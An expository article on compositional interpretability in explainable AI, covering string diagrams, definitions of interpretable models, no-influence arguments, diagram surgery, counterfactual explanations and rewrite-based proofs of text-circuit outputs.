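# Explaining AI models by rewriting their string diagrams

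## What a compositional model is and when it counts as interpretable

Compositional interpretability is an approach to explaining AI models that starts from how a model is wired together. It applies to models made of named parts whose meanings people can state. The question is whether someone can prove, in steps a person can read, why a given output of such a model follows from its input. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues at the quantum computing company Quantinuum (2024), proposed a general framework for answering it. In this framework, one draws a model as a diagram of boxes and wires, attaches meanings to both, and explains outputs by reasoning about the diagram. The most ambitious form of this reasoning is a rewrite explanation, in which one replaces pieces of the diagram with equal pieces until only the output remains.

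The proposal belongs to explainable AI (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models intelligible, and it takes a side in the field's old division between intrinsically interpretable models and post-hoc explanations. An intrinsically interpretable model is designed to be readable. The usual examples are short decision lists, decision trees and linear models with few weights. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to be readable. LIME, for instance, fits a small linear model to the behaviour of a large one near a single input and reports the coefficients as the importance of each feature. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra salary that would have got an applicant a loan. Most post-hoc methods work from the inputs and outputs because,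 in most networks, only those have a known meaning, even when the parameters are public.

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model itself. For high-stakes decisions, she advised using models that need no such explanation. Tull and colleagues take up her objection and want to extend the range of such models beyond lists and linear formulas. To do that, they need to say exactly what the parts of a model are.

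### String diagrams

A string diagram is a formal drawing of a process. A wire stands for a variable, such as a person's age or the current state of a character in a story. A box stands for an operation whose inputs are the wires below it and whose outputs are the wires above it, so the diagram runs from bottom to top. Joining the output of a box f to the input of a box g gives the sequential composite g∘f, which means "f, then g". Placing f beside g gives the parallel composite f⊗g, in which each box works on its own wires. A box with no input wires, called a state, supplies a value. A wire with no box on it stands for the operation that leaves its input unchanged.

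The diagrams are as rigorous as equations, and some algebraic laws are built into the notation. In algebra, the equality of (h∘g)∘f and h∘(g∘f) has to be stated as a law, but in a diagram both are the same three boxes in a column. Boxes on separate wires can slide past each other, so the order of two unconnected operations doesn't matter. The mathematics behind the notation is category theory, the study of processes and how they compose.

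The diagrams also use discarding, which ends a wire and throws its value away, and copying, which splits a wire in two. A *channel* is a process for which discarding all the outputs is the same as discarding the inputs. Every ordinary function is a channel, because running a function and ignoring the result is the same as never running it. In the probabilistic case, a box from X to Y is a table of non-negative numbers M(y|x). Composing it with a box N from Y to Z sums over the wire between them, giving Σ_y N(z|y)M(y|x), and discarding Y sums over its values. The box M is therefore a channel exactly when Σ_y M(y|x) = 1 for every x, which means that each input gives a probability distribution over outputs. Discarding only one of two outputs gives the marginal distribution of the other. In quantum theory, discarding is the trace, and the channels are the operations that take every valid quantum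 state to a valid quantum state.

Copying is less universal. If you toss a coin and copy the result, the copies always agree, but two separate tosses may not. So unless a process is deterministic, copying its output differs from copying its input and running the process on each copy. Quantum processes have no general copying operation, so arguments that rely on copying apply only to classical models.

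Text circuits apply the notation to language. Each person or thing in a text has a wire, and words are boxes that act on those wires. The circuit for "Bob is in the kitchen. Alice follows Bob", shortened from an example by Tull and colleagues, has three vertical wires, labelled from left to right Alice, Bob and kitchen. A box "is in" sits across the Bob and kitchen wires, and Alice's wire runs past it. Above it, a box "follows" sits across the Alice and Bob wires. To ask "Where is Alice?", we attach a question box to the top of Alice's wire and discard the other two wires. The wire that leaves the question box carries the answer. Both word boxes touch Bob's wire, so neither can slide past the other, and reversing the two sentences gives a different circuit.

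DisCoCirc, the framework that builds models from text circuits, covers more grammar than this. Adjectives and verbs such as "laughs" act on one wire, and verbs such as "likes" act on two. An adverb is a box with a hole for the verb it modifies. The circuits in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) use separate types of wire for people, objects and locations. They treat "to" in "Alice moved to the park" as a box with a hole that "moved" fills.

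### From a drawing to a model

The definition of a compositional model keeps the drawing apart from its implementation. On the side of the drawing, Tull and colleagues begin with a *signature*, which consists of a set of variables, a set of generators (the basic boxes, each with its list of input and output wires) and a set of equations between diagrams built from those generators. The set of equations may be empty. For the kitchen text, a small signature would have a variable N for nouns and a variable A for answers, with the generators

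- is-in: N⊗N → N⊗N
- follows: N⊗N → N⊗N
- where: N → A

An equation might be that asking where a follower is gives the same result as asking where the person in front is. The signature generates the *structure category*, which contains every diagram that can be drawn with these boxes. Two diagrams count as the same if the equations and the ordinary rules for sliding boxes turn one into the other in finitely many steps. The category includes the kitchen circuit, a circuit for ten people following one another, and the box "follows" on its own.

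The implementation side is a *semantics category*, a collection of actual processes such as functions between spaces of real numbers, probability channels or quantum operations. A map ⟦−⟧ connects the two sides. It assigns a concrete space to each variable and a concrete process to each generator, and it must respect the wiring, so that ⟦g∘f⟧ = ⟦g⟧∘⟦f⟧ and ⟦f⊗g⟧ = ⟦f⟧⊗⟦g⟧. The concrete processes must also obey every equation in the signature. Category theorists call such a map a functor, and this definition is standard in categorical logic, where it goes back to William Lawvere's work in 1963. An engineer has to implement only the generators, because they determine the behaviour of every larger diagram. For example, the same implementation of "follows" works for Alice and Bob and for any other pair.

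The kitchen circuit can therefore be implemented in different ways. In a neural implementation, N becomes a space of d real numbers and "follows" becomes a neural network that takes 2d numbers to 2d numbers. In a quantum implementation, N becomes a register of k qubits and "follows" becomes a circuit of gates on 2k qubits, with a separate set of trainable parameters for each word. Placing two wires side by side adds their dimensions in the neural case, giving 2d, and multiplies them in the quantum case, giving 2^k × 2^k. The two quantum registers can also be entangled, in which case the states of the separate wires don't determine the state of the pair. The drawing is the same for both implementations, and an argument that uses only the drawing and its equations holds for both, provided the argument doesn't involve copying.

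### What an interpretation adds

Any neural network is already a string diagram, with a box for every weight, bias and activation function, but this doesn't make it readable because the diagram doesn't show what the neurons mean. Tull and colleagues therefore treat an interpretation as extra information that someone supplies, in the form of partial maps from the model into a collection of "human-friendly" terms. The *abstract interpretation* assigns names to variables and generators, and the *concrete interpretation* assigns names to particular values and processes in the implementation. Where both apply to the same part, the names must agree.

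The worked example is a model that predicts how slippery the ground outside a house will be. A season wire splits and feeds two boxes, one that outputs whether the sprinkler is on and one that outputs the average rainfall. A third box combines these into wetness, and a fourth turns wetness into slipperiness. An abstract interpretation names a wire "sprinkler", and a concrete interpretation gives meanings to the values on that wire, with 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The concrete interpretation depends on the wire as well as the value, because 0.5 could be a degree of brightness on one wire and a size on another.

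An interpretation is *complete* when every variable and every generator has a name. It is a complete *concrete* interpretation when every possible value of every variable also has a meaning. This standard is hard to meet. One of the paper's own examples fails it, because slipperiness can be any real number but only numbers between 0 and 1 are given meanings. Restricting slipperiness to that range would fix this. The problem is harder for quantum models, since a register meant to represent some feature has a continuum of possible states and it is unclear what most of them would mean. Their variables and generators can still be given abstract names without difficulty.

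A *compositionally interpretable* (CI) model is a compositional model with a complete interpretation. The interpretation need not be concrete, but Tull and colleagues think the idea is most useful when the interpretation is concrete and the model's structure matches structure in whatever it describes. They do not define "human-friendly" and leave the researcher or user to judge which terms are meaningful in their setting.

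### Which models qualify

Decision lists easily count as interpretable. Tull and colleagues take one from Rudin that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three; otherwise it predicts none. Rudin reports that it performs as well as COMPAS, a proprietary model for the same kind of prediction. In its diagram, the wires for sex, age and prior offences split and run into boxes such as "age 21–23", pairs of conditions meet in an "and" box, and a last box returns the first rule that applies. Every box is a question a person could ask, and every wire carries an age, a sex, a count or a yes-or-no answer.

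A linear model computes w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b. Its diagram has a box for each weight, followed by a sum. Each weight can be read as the strength of association between a feature and the output. XAI researchers normally call such a model interpretable only if few of its weights are nonzero. Tull and colleagues count a sparse linear model as a CI model because its parts have meanings, so a linear model with ten thousand meaningful features is also a CI model, though it is harder to understand. An enormous decision list is a CI model too, even though the reader may need software to trace a decision.

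Causal models count as interpretable when their variables have interpretations, as in the slippery-ground example, where each box is the mechanism by which some variables cause another. The variables need interpretations because one can treat any neural network's computation as a causal model, with neurons as variables, without learning what the neurons represent. Text circuits count as interpretable only at the abstract level, where the Alice wire represents Alice and the box "follows" represents what that word does to its two nouns. No one can say what a given list of d numbers on the Alice wire means.

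A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, can also be drawn as a string diagram. Word embeddings and position information enter at the bottom. Several attention heads process them in parallel, each using four learned linear maps and some fixed operations, and another neural network follows. The input words have meanings, but the spaces inside the heads and the learned maps between them have none by default, so the interpretation covers the diagram's boundary and little of its interior. Tull and colleagues accept that labels found after training could in principle fill the gaps and turn a transformer into a CI model. They think this is unlikely, because a network need not use human concepts or keep each one in a single place.

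How much the definition excludes depends on how finely one draws the model. A recurrent neural network reads a text word by word and updates one hidden state, so it can be drawn as a column of word boxes on a single wire. Tull and colleagues label each box with its word and the wire as a space of "meaning", a label they admit is somewhat vague, and so treat the diagram as interpreted. If the same network is drawn neuron by neuron, it no longer has a complete interpretation. At the coarsest extreme, a transformer drawn as one box from a text to a predicted next word has a name for every part but explains nothing. To exclude such cases, Tull and colleagues reserve the term CI for models with *rich* structure, meaning many interpreted parts that one can recombine to compute other things of interest, as one can compute the effects of interventions from the parts of a causal model. But the definition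 doesn't specify how rich the structure must be.

### Two stricter definitions

Duneau defines the term more narrowly, for models of language. A *syntax* is a map e that sends each text to the diagram of its grammatical parts. A model M is syntactically compositional when M = e;g, meaning that it first parses the text and then applies a map g that assigns a value to every diagram, including those of fragments such as "to the park" that are not texts themselves. The model is compositionally interpretable when the meaning of the language, as people understand it, factors through the same syntax. One can then compare the model's output for any fragment with a statement in English of what that fragment means.

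Duneau's definition requires more of the labels than Tull and colleagues do. They require names for the parts but not an account of how the names combine. They consider also requiring meanings to compose as boxes do, but decide against it on the ground that most models in XAI have no such structured set of terms. Duneau's definition in effect does require this, and text circuits still qualify because grammar determines both the wiring and how word meanings combine. A recurrent network does not qualify relative to a grammatical syntax, because it builds its state from left to right and has no separate value for a grammatical phrase. A transformer that answered every question exactly as if it had composed the word meanings would also fail. Duneau calls such a model semantically compositional, because a suitable g exists, though nobody has it available to inspect.

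Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) make a different criticism in their position paper, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*. They argue that some definitions of interpretability, including that of Tull and colleagues, offer no formal way to verify that a model is interpretable and no principles for designing one. They define interpretability relative to a particular user and require four properties, which they call symmetries.

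*Inference equivariance* requires that the user can predict the model. Translating an input and then applying the user's mental model P_h must give the same result as running the model P and then translating its output, that is, τ∘P = P_h∘τ, where τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's terms. Checking this input by input is infeasible even for black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels, of which there are 2^100, or about 10^30. *Information invariance* makes the check more manageable by requiring a much smaller summary of the input, such that anyone who knows the summary learns nothing more about the output from the original input. *Concept-closure invariance* requires that a term and its translation apply to the same objects, so "black" can be translated as "noir" but not as "un".

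The remaining property, *structural invariance*, requires the model to come from a family that the user can reason about. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate it with a model of "exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1", which computes a score α(x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂) + β and converts it to a probability. A student who thinks only in weighted sums cannot reproduce this model, because any weighted sum gives (1,0) and (0,1) the same total score as (0,0) and (1,1), so it cannot score both (1,0) and (0,1) higher than both (0,0) and (1,1). A researcher who can also use the term max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 1} can reproduce the model exactly by giving that term the weight −2α.

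These conditions change which models count as interpretable. A short decision list about age and prior offences passes for anyone who can follow if-then rules. A list of ten thousand rules would fail for a user who can follow only a few, though Tull and colleagues would still count it as interpretable. A decision tree over raw pixels fails because pixels are not concepts that people reason with, but it arguably passes under the 2024 definition, since "is this pixel bright?" has a definite meaning. Barbiero and colleagues also rule out models that pass from concepts to outputs through an unconstrained deep network. By that standard a neural text circuit would fail, since its word boxes are such networks and its noun wires carry uninterpreted vectors. The framework does not cover quantum circuits, because it rests on classical probability, which allows copying.

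Barbiero and colleagues make these exclusions by taking the user's set of mental models as given, so their promised test of interpretability depends on first measuring a fact about human psychology. Yet their definition does exclude a text circuit with random, untrained weights. Such a circuit has a name for every wire and box and factors through the grammar of the language, so it is compositionally interpretable for both Tull and colleagues and Duneau, even though its "follows" box bears no relation to following. On those two definitions, the names come from the model's design, and only the equations that the trained model satisfies can give assurance that a box behaves as its name suggests.

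## What the wiring rules out, and what changing the diagram shows

Some explanations need only the diagram and the ability to run it, without any equations about what a particular word or box does. A no-influence argument proves from the wiring that a given input cannot affect a given output. In diagram surgery, one changes part of the diagram and sees how the output changes. Tull and colleagues offer both as simpler relatives of rewrite explanations.

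### No-influence arguments

Take a channel c with inputs A and B and outputs C and D. The input B has no influence on C when there is a channel d from A to C such that

(id_C ⊗ disc_D) ∘ c = d ⊗ disc_B

where disc means discarding and id_C is a plain wire. On the left, one runs c and throws away D. On the right, one throws away B at the start and computes C from A alone. For probabilities the equation becomes Σ_y c(x,y|a,b) = d(x|a), so the distribution of C is the same for every value of B.

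Physicists call this condition non-signalling. If two distant people share a device, and each has one input and one output, neither should be able to work out the other's input from their own side, since otherwise they could send messages faster than light. Coecke (2014), in *Terminality implies non-signalling*, derived the condition for two parties with no path between them, assuming that every process is a channel. The lack of a path matters too, because a channel can still carry signals. Coecke's example is the process that swaps two wires, which is a channel but carries each party's input to the other.

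Kissinger, Hoban and Coecke (2017), in *Equivalence of relativistic causal structure and process terminality*, extended the proof to any diagram without loops. Suppose we keep some outputs and discard the rest, then mark every box that has a directed path to a kept output. An unmarked box cannot feed a marked one, or it would also have a path to a kept output. Since the diagram is finite and has no loops, some unmarked box feeds no other box, so all its outputs are discarded. It is a channel, so we can erase it and discard its inputs instead. Repeating this step removes every unmarked box, and any input whose paths led only to unmarked boxes now ends in a discard. Tull and colleagues describe this as letting discards "fall through" the diagram.

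Their example is the text "Alice hired Bob and then spoke to Claire". Draw the wires in the order Bob, Alice, Claire, so that each box sits across neighbouring wires. The box h ("hired") acts on Bob and Alice, and above it the box s ("spoke to") acts on Alice and Claire. To find out about Bob, we discard the final states of Alice and Claire:

1. The diagram begins as (id_Bob ⊗ disc_Alice ⊗ disc_Claire) ∘ (id_Bob ⊗ s) ∘ (h ⊗ id_Claire).
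2. Both outputs of s end in discards, so s disappears, leaving (id_Bob ⊗ disc_Alice ⊗ disc_Claire) ∘ (h ⊗ id_Claire).
3. Claire's wire now runs straight into its discard, so the diagram is ((id_Bob ⊗ disc_Alice) ∘ h) ⊗ disc_Claire.

Bob's final state therefore depends on "hired" and on the initial states of Bob and Alice. It cannot depend on Claire, or on what the model has learned about "spoke to". Claire's final state can depend on Bob, because a path runs from Bob through "hired" to Alice, and from Alice through "spoke to" to Claire. If someone asks the model whether Bob is employed, the explanation can leave out everything to do with Claire, and we know this before looking at any trained parameters. Less can be left out when a story's characters keep meeting, since most of the earlier boxes will soon have a path to everyone.

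### Where the argument stops

A path shows only that influence is possible. A box's output may not depend on one of its inputs, and two routes may cancel, as when a circuit copies a number and subtracts one copy from the other. So the "spoke to" box might leave Claire's state unchanged, and finding out requires examining the box or running it.

The argument also fails when boxes are not channels. Suppose that "spoke to" were a filter that kept only those cases in which Alice and Claire agreed about something. Claire's state would then be evidence about Alice's, and through the hiring it could be evidence about Bob's. A discard cannot pass through the filter, because running the filter and ignoring the result is different from never running it. Quantum models have the same problem when they keep only the runs with a particular measurement outcome. *Operational locality in global theories*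 (2017) gives this case as an exception to the channel condition. Kissinger and colleagues give an extreme example, in which one such outcome bends a wire back on itself and lets the input of a later box reach the output of an earlier one. They also prove that the rule holds for all circuits only if every box is a channel, because applying the rule to a single box and keeping none of its outputs gives the definition of a channel. DisCoCat, an older relative of DisCoCirc, joins word meanings with bent wires that are not channels, so one cannot read no-influence constraints off its diagrams in this way.

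Tull and colleagues note in a footnote that the behaviour in the hiring example may be wrong for texts whose sentence order should not matter, and that channels may then be the wrong choice for words. Reversing the earlier kitchen text gives an example. In "Alice follows Bob. Bob is in the kitchen", the "is in" box comes last and touches only Bob and the kitchen. To ask where Alice is, we discard both of those wires, and the "is in" box disappears from the diagram. The same property makes the hiring example easy to explain, but here it means that no amount of training can make the answer depend on the sentence that places Bob in the kitchen. A reader who takes the two sentences as describing one scene would use that sentence.

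In a fully connected neural network, every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, so every input has a path to every output. Discarding all but one output removes the last boxes for the others, but every input still has a path to the remaining output. An equation stating that an input has no influence on an output could hold exactly if the weights happened to be zero or to cancel, but Tull and colleagues expect such equations to hold at most approximately in a trained deep network. Researchers therefore use feature-attribution methods to estimate how strongly each feature affects the output. These estimates describe one trained network, often near one input, whereas the wiring argument holds for every input and every setting of the parameters.

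### Diagram surgery

The term "surgery" comes from causal inference. *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery* (Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi, 2018) draws a causal model as a string diagram with one box for each variable and defines an intervention as an operation on the diagram. Cutting the diagram at a variable means removing the box that produces it, discarding that box's inputs, and supplying a uniformly random value instead. The other boxes are unchanged. A randomised trial makes the same kind of cut when it assigns treatments without regard to people's backgrounds.

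In the worked example, a hidden factor such as a gene or a stressful job may lead people both to smoke and to get cancer, and smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs. In the made-up data, 68% of smokers and 19% of non-smokers get cancer. Cutting the hidden factor's effect on smoking changes these figures to 54% and 25%, so the hidden factor explains only part of the gap. Nobody can run the cut diagram directly, because the boxes attached to the hidden factor are unknown. Jacobs and colleagues solve this by separating the step from smoking to tar from the rest of the diagram. Tar appears in 59% of smokers. The chance of cancer, averaged over the whole population's smoking habits, is 76% with tar and 23% without it, so the chance for someone made to smoke is about 0.59 × 0.76 + 0.41 × 0.23 = 0.54.

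Anyone who has a copy of an AI model can run every box in its diagram, so they can perform surgery by altering the diagram and running the result. Tull and colleagues extend surgery, which takes several forms, from causal models to diagrams of any kind.

To probe a wire in a classical model, one copies it and attaches a classifier d from the unreadable space V to a set of labels that people understand. In a recurrent network reading a film review, a sentiment classifier attached after each word would show how the predicted sentiment changes after "not" and "good". Discarding the label removes the classifier and the copy, so a classical probe doesn't change the original output. A quantum probe generally disturbs the state it reads. Tull and colleagues object to post-hoc methods because activity in a network may accompany a concept without playing the concept's role in human reasoning. This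 objection also applies to probes, since a classifier may find "positive" on a wire even though later boxes don't use it.

To find out whether they do, one can discard whatever arrives on V and supply a fixed state v instead, which in causal modelling is the intervention do(V = v). The no-influence argument still applies, so setting V cannot change an output to which V has no path. The result is harder to interpret. In a text circuit, an arbitrary vector on Bob's wire doesn't describe any particular Bob, and it may be unlike anything the later boxes were trained on. Tull and colleagues list unreliable behaviour on unfamiliar inputs among the faults of explanations that perturb a model, and the same objection applies to setting an internal wire.

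The effect of replacing a box is often easier to interpret. When the model answers that Bob is employed, one can remove "hired" or replace it with "fired" and check that the answer changes. Tull and colleagues present this as a thought experiment and report no trained model that passes it. They also ask what the method offers beyond typing "Alice fired Bob" into a black box. They reply that the wiring has already excluded Claire, and that the remaining piece of the diagram is smaller and may take less work to analyse. That is a fair but modest gain, because words are boxes in a text circuit, so changing a box is the same as changing the input text.

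The gain is larger in models whose internal boxes have their own meanings. An intervention on a causal model may replace the box for a variable with any other channel, even one with different inputs, as long as this creates no loops. Tull and colleagues give the example of a public-health policy under which people under 21 have a 90% chance of not smoking and everyone else behaves as before. The new box for smoking needs age as an input, which the old one did not, so changing the values fed into the original model could not express this policy.

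### Counterfactual explanations as a special case

A counterfactual explanation is surgery that changes only the states at the bottom of the diagram. In an example from Tull and colleagues, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan with a £5,000 higher salary and two pets. There are usually many such changes, and which one counts as smallest depends on the chosen measure of distance.

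Surgery inside the model can explain more than changing its inputs alone. Suppose a model has inputs X₁ and X₂, two interpreted variables V₁ and V₂ in the middle, and an output O computed from V₁ and V₂. The input (x₁, x₂) gives the output o, and changing x₂ to x₂′ gives o′. An ordinary counterfactual explanation ends there. Someone who can see inside the model also sees that the new input sets V₂ to v. They can then set V₂ to v directly and find that the output is o′ whatever the value of V₁. The change in X₂ therefore mattered because it changed V₂, and any other input that sets V₂ to v also gives o′. If V₂ stood for whether the applicant can afford the repayments, she would learn which judgement went against her as well as one way to reverse it.

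### Facts about the model and facts about the world

Such an explanation shows what the model would decide if some inputs changed and the others stayed fixed, so it can mislead when taken as advice. The loan example is especially easy to misread this way because the bank really does use the model to decide, and two pets and a higher salary would get this applicant the loan. But buying pets would not make her more likely to repay it, and a change that raises her salary may also change other things the bank looks at.

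For this reason Tull and colleagues reject the common claim that a counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual in Judea Pearl's sense. To answer "Had Mary taken an aspirin last night, would she still have woken with a headache?", Pearl's method infers the background conditions from what did happen, keeps them fixed, sets aspirin to "yes" and recomputes everything that depends on it. This needs a causal model of how the variables produce one another. The bank's model takes salary, age and pets as given and does not represent what causes them, so it cannot be used to work out what else would change if one of them did.

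A model of association can predict accurately without showing what would happen if someone acted differently. In another of the paper's examples, a model correctly gives someone a 15% chance of a stroke within five years, based on age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. LIME's linear approximation assigns exercise a weight of +0.2 and body mass index a weight of −0.1. These weights may describe the model well near this person, but it would still be foolish to stop exercising because of them. Exercise affects body mass index, and the model may have picked up a correlation that has nothing to do with preventing strokes.

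Opening the model up does not remove this problem. In the example with two intermediate variables, the finding that V₂ decides the outcome describes the model's causal structure, even when V₂ has a clear name. It can guide action only if the model's boxes correspond to mechanisms in the world, and showing that takes separate evidence, such as experiments or established knowledge of the domain. Someone auditing the bank's decisions may need only facts about the model, but an applicant or patient deciding what to do next also needs the model to match those mechanisms.

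### Equal and unequal diagrams

Surgery turns a diagram D into a diagram D′ that usually computes something else, and we learn from the difference between their outputs. Rewriting replaces a piece of D with an equal piece, so D and D′ compute the same thing. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes visual manipulations of diagrams as proofs that two processes behave alike, which applies to rewriting but not to surgery. No-influence arguments are rewriting, because passing a discard through a channel produces an equal diagram. *Markov categories, causal theories, and the do-calculus* (2022) calls this step "discard surgery", although it doesn't change what the diagram computes.

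The two methods support different conclusions. If replacing "hired" with "fired" changes the answer from yes to no, then the answer depends on the verb, but the comparison gives no reason why "hired" should lead to yes. If the answer stays the same, the only finding is that these two verbs agree in this circuit. Claims containing the word "whatever" are harder still. In the example above, v on V₂ gave o′ whatever the value of V₁. One can check this by trial if V₁ has three possible values, but not if it can be any real number. What the claim needs is an equation,

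g ∘ (id_V₁ ⊗ v) = o′ ∘ disc_V₁

where g is the box that computes the output. On the left, v enters g alongside an arbitrary V₁, and on the right one discards V₁ and returns o′. Surgery may be how someone comes to suspect such an equation. Once they have established it, they can put the right-hand side in place of the left wherever it occurs in a diagram, and derive the output without running the box again.

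## Rewrite explanations: the definition and how the argument runs

A rewrite explanation chains several replacements of this kind into a proof. Tull and colleagues call this the most direct and the most speculative of their forms of explanation. The technique is standard in category theory, and researchers already use it to work out whether a causal diagram and some observational data determine the effect of an intervention. Tull and colleagues propose treating such a derivation as an explanation of an AI model's output, provided a person can read every diagram in the equations.

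### The definition

Tull and colleagues start by defining an *interpreted diagram*, a string diagram whose wires are named variables of the model and whose boxes are named processes in its implementation. Boxes other than generators, such as one for "reliable" or for the answer "no", may appear if someone has given a meaning to the state or function they stand for. Since the boxes are implemented processes, an equation between two interpreted diagrams is a claim about what the model computes, so it can be true of one trained network and false of another with the same drawing.

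A *rewrite explanation* for an equality D = D′ then consists of

- a list of equations D₁ = D₁′, …, Dₙ = Dₙ′, each between interpreted diagrams
- a rewriting proof that these equations imply D = D′

An explanation of an approximate equality D ≈ D′ uses approximate equations instead of exact ones. This requires a measure of distance between processes that is compatible with composition, so that an error in one piece has a bounded effect on the whole diagram.

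Typically D is the model's diagram with a particular input attached at the bottom, and D′ is the output alone. To build the proof, you find a piece of D that matches one side of an equation in the list, box for box and wire for wire, and replace it with the other side. The replacement fits because both sides have the same input and output wires. You repeat this on each new diagram until only the output remains. The method requires access to the inside of the model, so it can't be used on a proprietary system whose parameters are secret.

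Each replacement is valid because the process a diagram computes depends only on what its pieces compute and how they connect. If L and R are the same process, then

h ∘ (L ⊗ id) ∘ k = h ∘ (R ⊗ id) ∘ k

for any boxes h and k that fit around them. The argument doesn't depend on what h and k do, so nobody needs to have studied them.

D′ can also be another diagram instead of an output. The explanation then shows why the model treats two inputs alike.

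### Following the rules of a decision list

For a rule-based model, a rewrite explanation amounts to reading the model. Take the decision list for predicting arrest, whose last box, "first", returns the first nonzero result from its three rules. For a person whom the middle rule catches, aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, Tull and colleagues build the explanation from one equation about age and one about prior offences. If the person is 22 and has two prior offences, these are

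(age 21–23) ∘ 22 = 1

(2–3 priors) ∘ 2 = 1

where 1 means "yes". The proof then runs as follows:

1. The wires for age and prior offences split to feed several boxes. Copying a definite value gives the same value twice, so each box receives its own 22 or its own 2.
2. The two equations replace the conditions of the middle rule with 1 and 1.
3. The "and" box turns these into a single 1.
4. Every rule in this list returns the same value, so "first" outputs 1 as soon as any of its inputs is 1. We can therefore replace it with the output 1 and discard whatever the other two rules return.

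These discards pass through the boxes of the other rules, removing each box and discarding its inputs instead. Only the rule for 18-to-20-year-olds uses the person's sex, so sex no longer appears in the diagram, and the proof therefore applies to both women and men. With the numbers changed, it also applies to everyone else aged 21 to 23 who has two or three prior offences.

Tull and colleagues explain a causal model's output in the same way. When the slippery-ground model predicts a slippery floor for autumn, they trace "autumn" through the boxes for the sprinkler and the rainfall, then through wetness to slipperiness. They think people ordinarily mean this kind of tracing when they call a rule-based model intrinsically interpretable, so the definition adds nothing new here.

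### Where is Alice?

It adds more when the boxes are trained networks, because the name "follows" doesn't reveal what a network does to the numbers on its wires. In the main example from Tull and colleagues, the text is "Bob is in the kitchen. Claire is in the garden. Alice follows Bob." and the question is "Where is Alice?" They suppose that the model's words obey two rules. Someone who follows another person is in the same location as that person, and if one thing is in another, then asking where it is gives the location of the thing it is in. The paper draws these rules as diagrams. In symbols, with the follower or the thing inside on the left-hand wire, one can write them as

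Follows: (where ⊗ disc) ∘ follows = disc ⊗ where

Is-in: (where ⊗ disc) ∘ is-in = disc ⊗ where

The left side of the Follows equation runs "follows" on Alice and Bob, queries Alice's location and discards Bob. The right side discards Alice without running "follows" and queries Bob's location. The Is-in equation does the same for Bob and the kitchen.

Put the wires in the order Alice, Bob, kitchen, Claire, garden, and call their initial states a, b, k, c and g. Since the question concerns Alice, we discard the other four wires at the top:

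1. The diagram begins as (where ⊗ disc ⊗ disc ⊗ disc ⊗ disc) ∘ (follows ⊗ id ⊗ id ⊗ id) ∘ (id ⊗ is-in ⊗ is-in) ∘ (a ⊗ b ⊗ k ⊗ c ⊗ g).
2. The discards on Claire and the garden fall through their "is in" box and remove c and g. This leaves (where ⊗ disc ⊗ disc) ∘ (follows ⊗ id) ∘ (id ⊗ is-in) ∘ (a ⊗ b ⊗ k).
3. The top of the diagram now contains the left side of the Follows equation. Replacing it gives (disc ⊗ where ⊗ disc) ∘ (id ⊗ is-in) ∘ (a ⊗ b ⊗ k).
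4. Alice's state runs straight into a discard and disappears, leaving (where ⊗ disc) ∘ is-in ∘ (b ⊗ k).
5. The Is-in equation turns this into (disc ⊗ where) ∘ (b ⊗ k), which is where ∘ k once Bob's state has gone too.
6. The kitchen's location is the kitchen, so where ∘ k = "kitchen".

In words, Alice is where Bob is, and Bob is in the kitchen. The last line uses another equation, about the kitchen's initial state. The model needs a similar equation for every place that can be an answer.

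### What the proof covers

Someone who runs the model on this text learns that it answers "kitchen" once. The proof applies to many other texts, because most of it never uses the particular states a and b. Steps 3 to 5 establish that

(where ⊗ disc ⊗ disc) ∘ (follows ⊗ id) ∘ (id ⊗ is-in) = disc ⊗ disc ⊗ where

for any states on the three wires. Alice and Bob may have done anything beforehand, provided it didn't involve the kitchen, since the discards on the right will remove all of it. Their names don't matter either, so the same proof works when Dave follows Erin. It also extends to longer stories. If one person is in the kitchen and nine others follow in a line, each behind the last, nine uses of the Follows equation and one of the Is-in equation show that the person at the back is in the kitchen too. The model need never have met a line of ten people in training.

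This is a much stronger claim than a good test score, and it requires more of the equations. The Follows equation must hold for every pair of states that can reach the box, and a neural implementation has too many such pairs to test them all.

The proof also requires the pattern to match, and fairly small changes to the text can prevent that. Consider "Bob is in the kitchen. Alice follows Bob. Claire follows Bob. Where is Claire?" The Follows equation turns this into a question about Bob. But the box from "Alice follows Bob" is now directly below the question, with Alice discarded, and neither equation applies to a question about the person in front. To continue, one needs another equation:

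Leader: (disc ⊗ where) ∘ follows = disc ⊗ where

This equation means that being followed does not change where a person is. Similarly, if an earlier sentence puts Dave in the kitchen, the proof needs an equation meaning that a kitchen stays where it is when someone enters. Without these equations, the model may well answer both questions correctly, but there is no proof that it will.

The equations also don't have to be true of the world. Suppose the "follows" box had learned nothing and passed both wires through unchanged. It would satisfy (where ⊗ disc) ∘ follows = where ⊗ disc, and a proof from that equation would show why the model keeps placing Alice wherever she was before she followed Bob. A rewrite explanation can account for mistakes as well as correct answers, which helps anyone trying to repair the model.

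### Is Claudio alive?

Another example from Tull and colleagues shows how an equation can remove parts of a story that the wiring alone would keep. They borrow a text that Coecke used in 2021 to describe the plot of a western, with the characters Harmonica, Claudio, Frank and Snaky. The question is "Is Claudio alive?", and the model answers "no". The explanation uses the fact that the boxes are channels and one equation about words, namely that "alive?" always returns "no" straight after "hanged". With the person who does the hanging on the left and the victim on the right, we can write it as

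(disc ⊗ alive?) ∘ hanged = no ∘ (disc ⊗ disc)

Since the question is about Claudio, we first discard the other characters at the top of the diagram. These discards fall through every event that has no path to him, which leaves the hanging as the last event on his wire. Next, the equation replaces "hanged" and the question above it with the answer "no" and a pair of discards. These new discards fall through everything that happened before the hanging, down to the characters' initial states, and only "no" remains.

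A no-influence argument could justify the first step but not the last. The events before the hanging have paths to Claudio, so going by the wiring alone, any of them might affect the answer. The equation about "hanged" makes them irrelevant. The result holds for any text in which hanging is the last thing that happens to the person in question, however long and complicated the earlier plot is.

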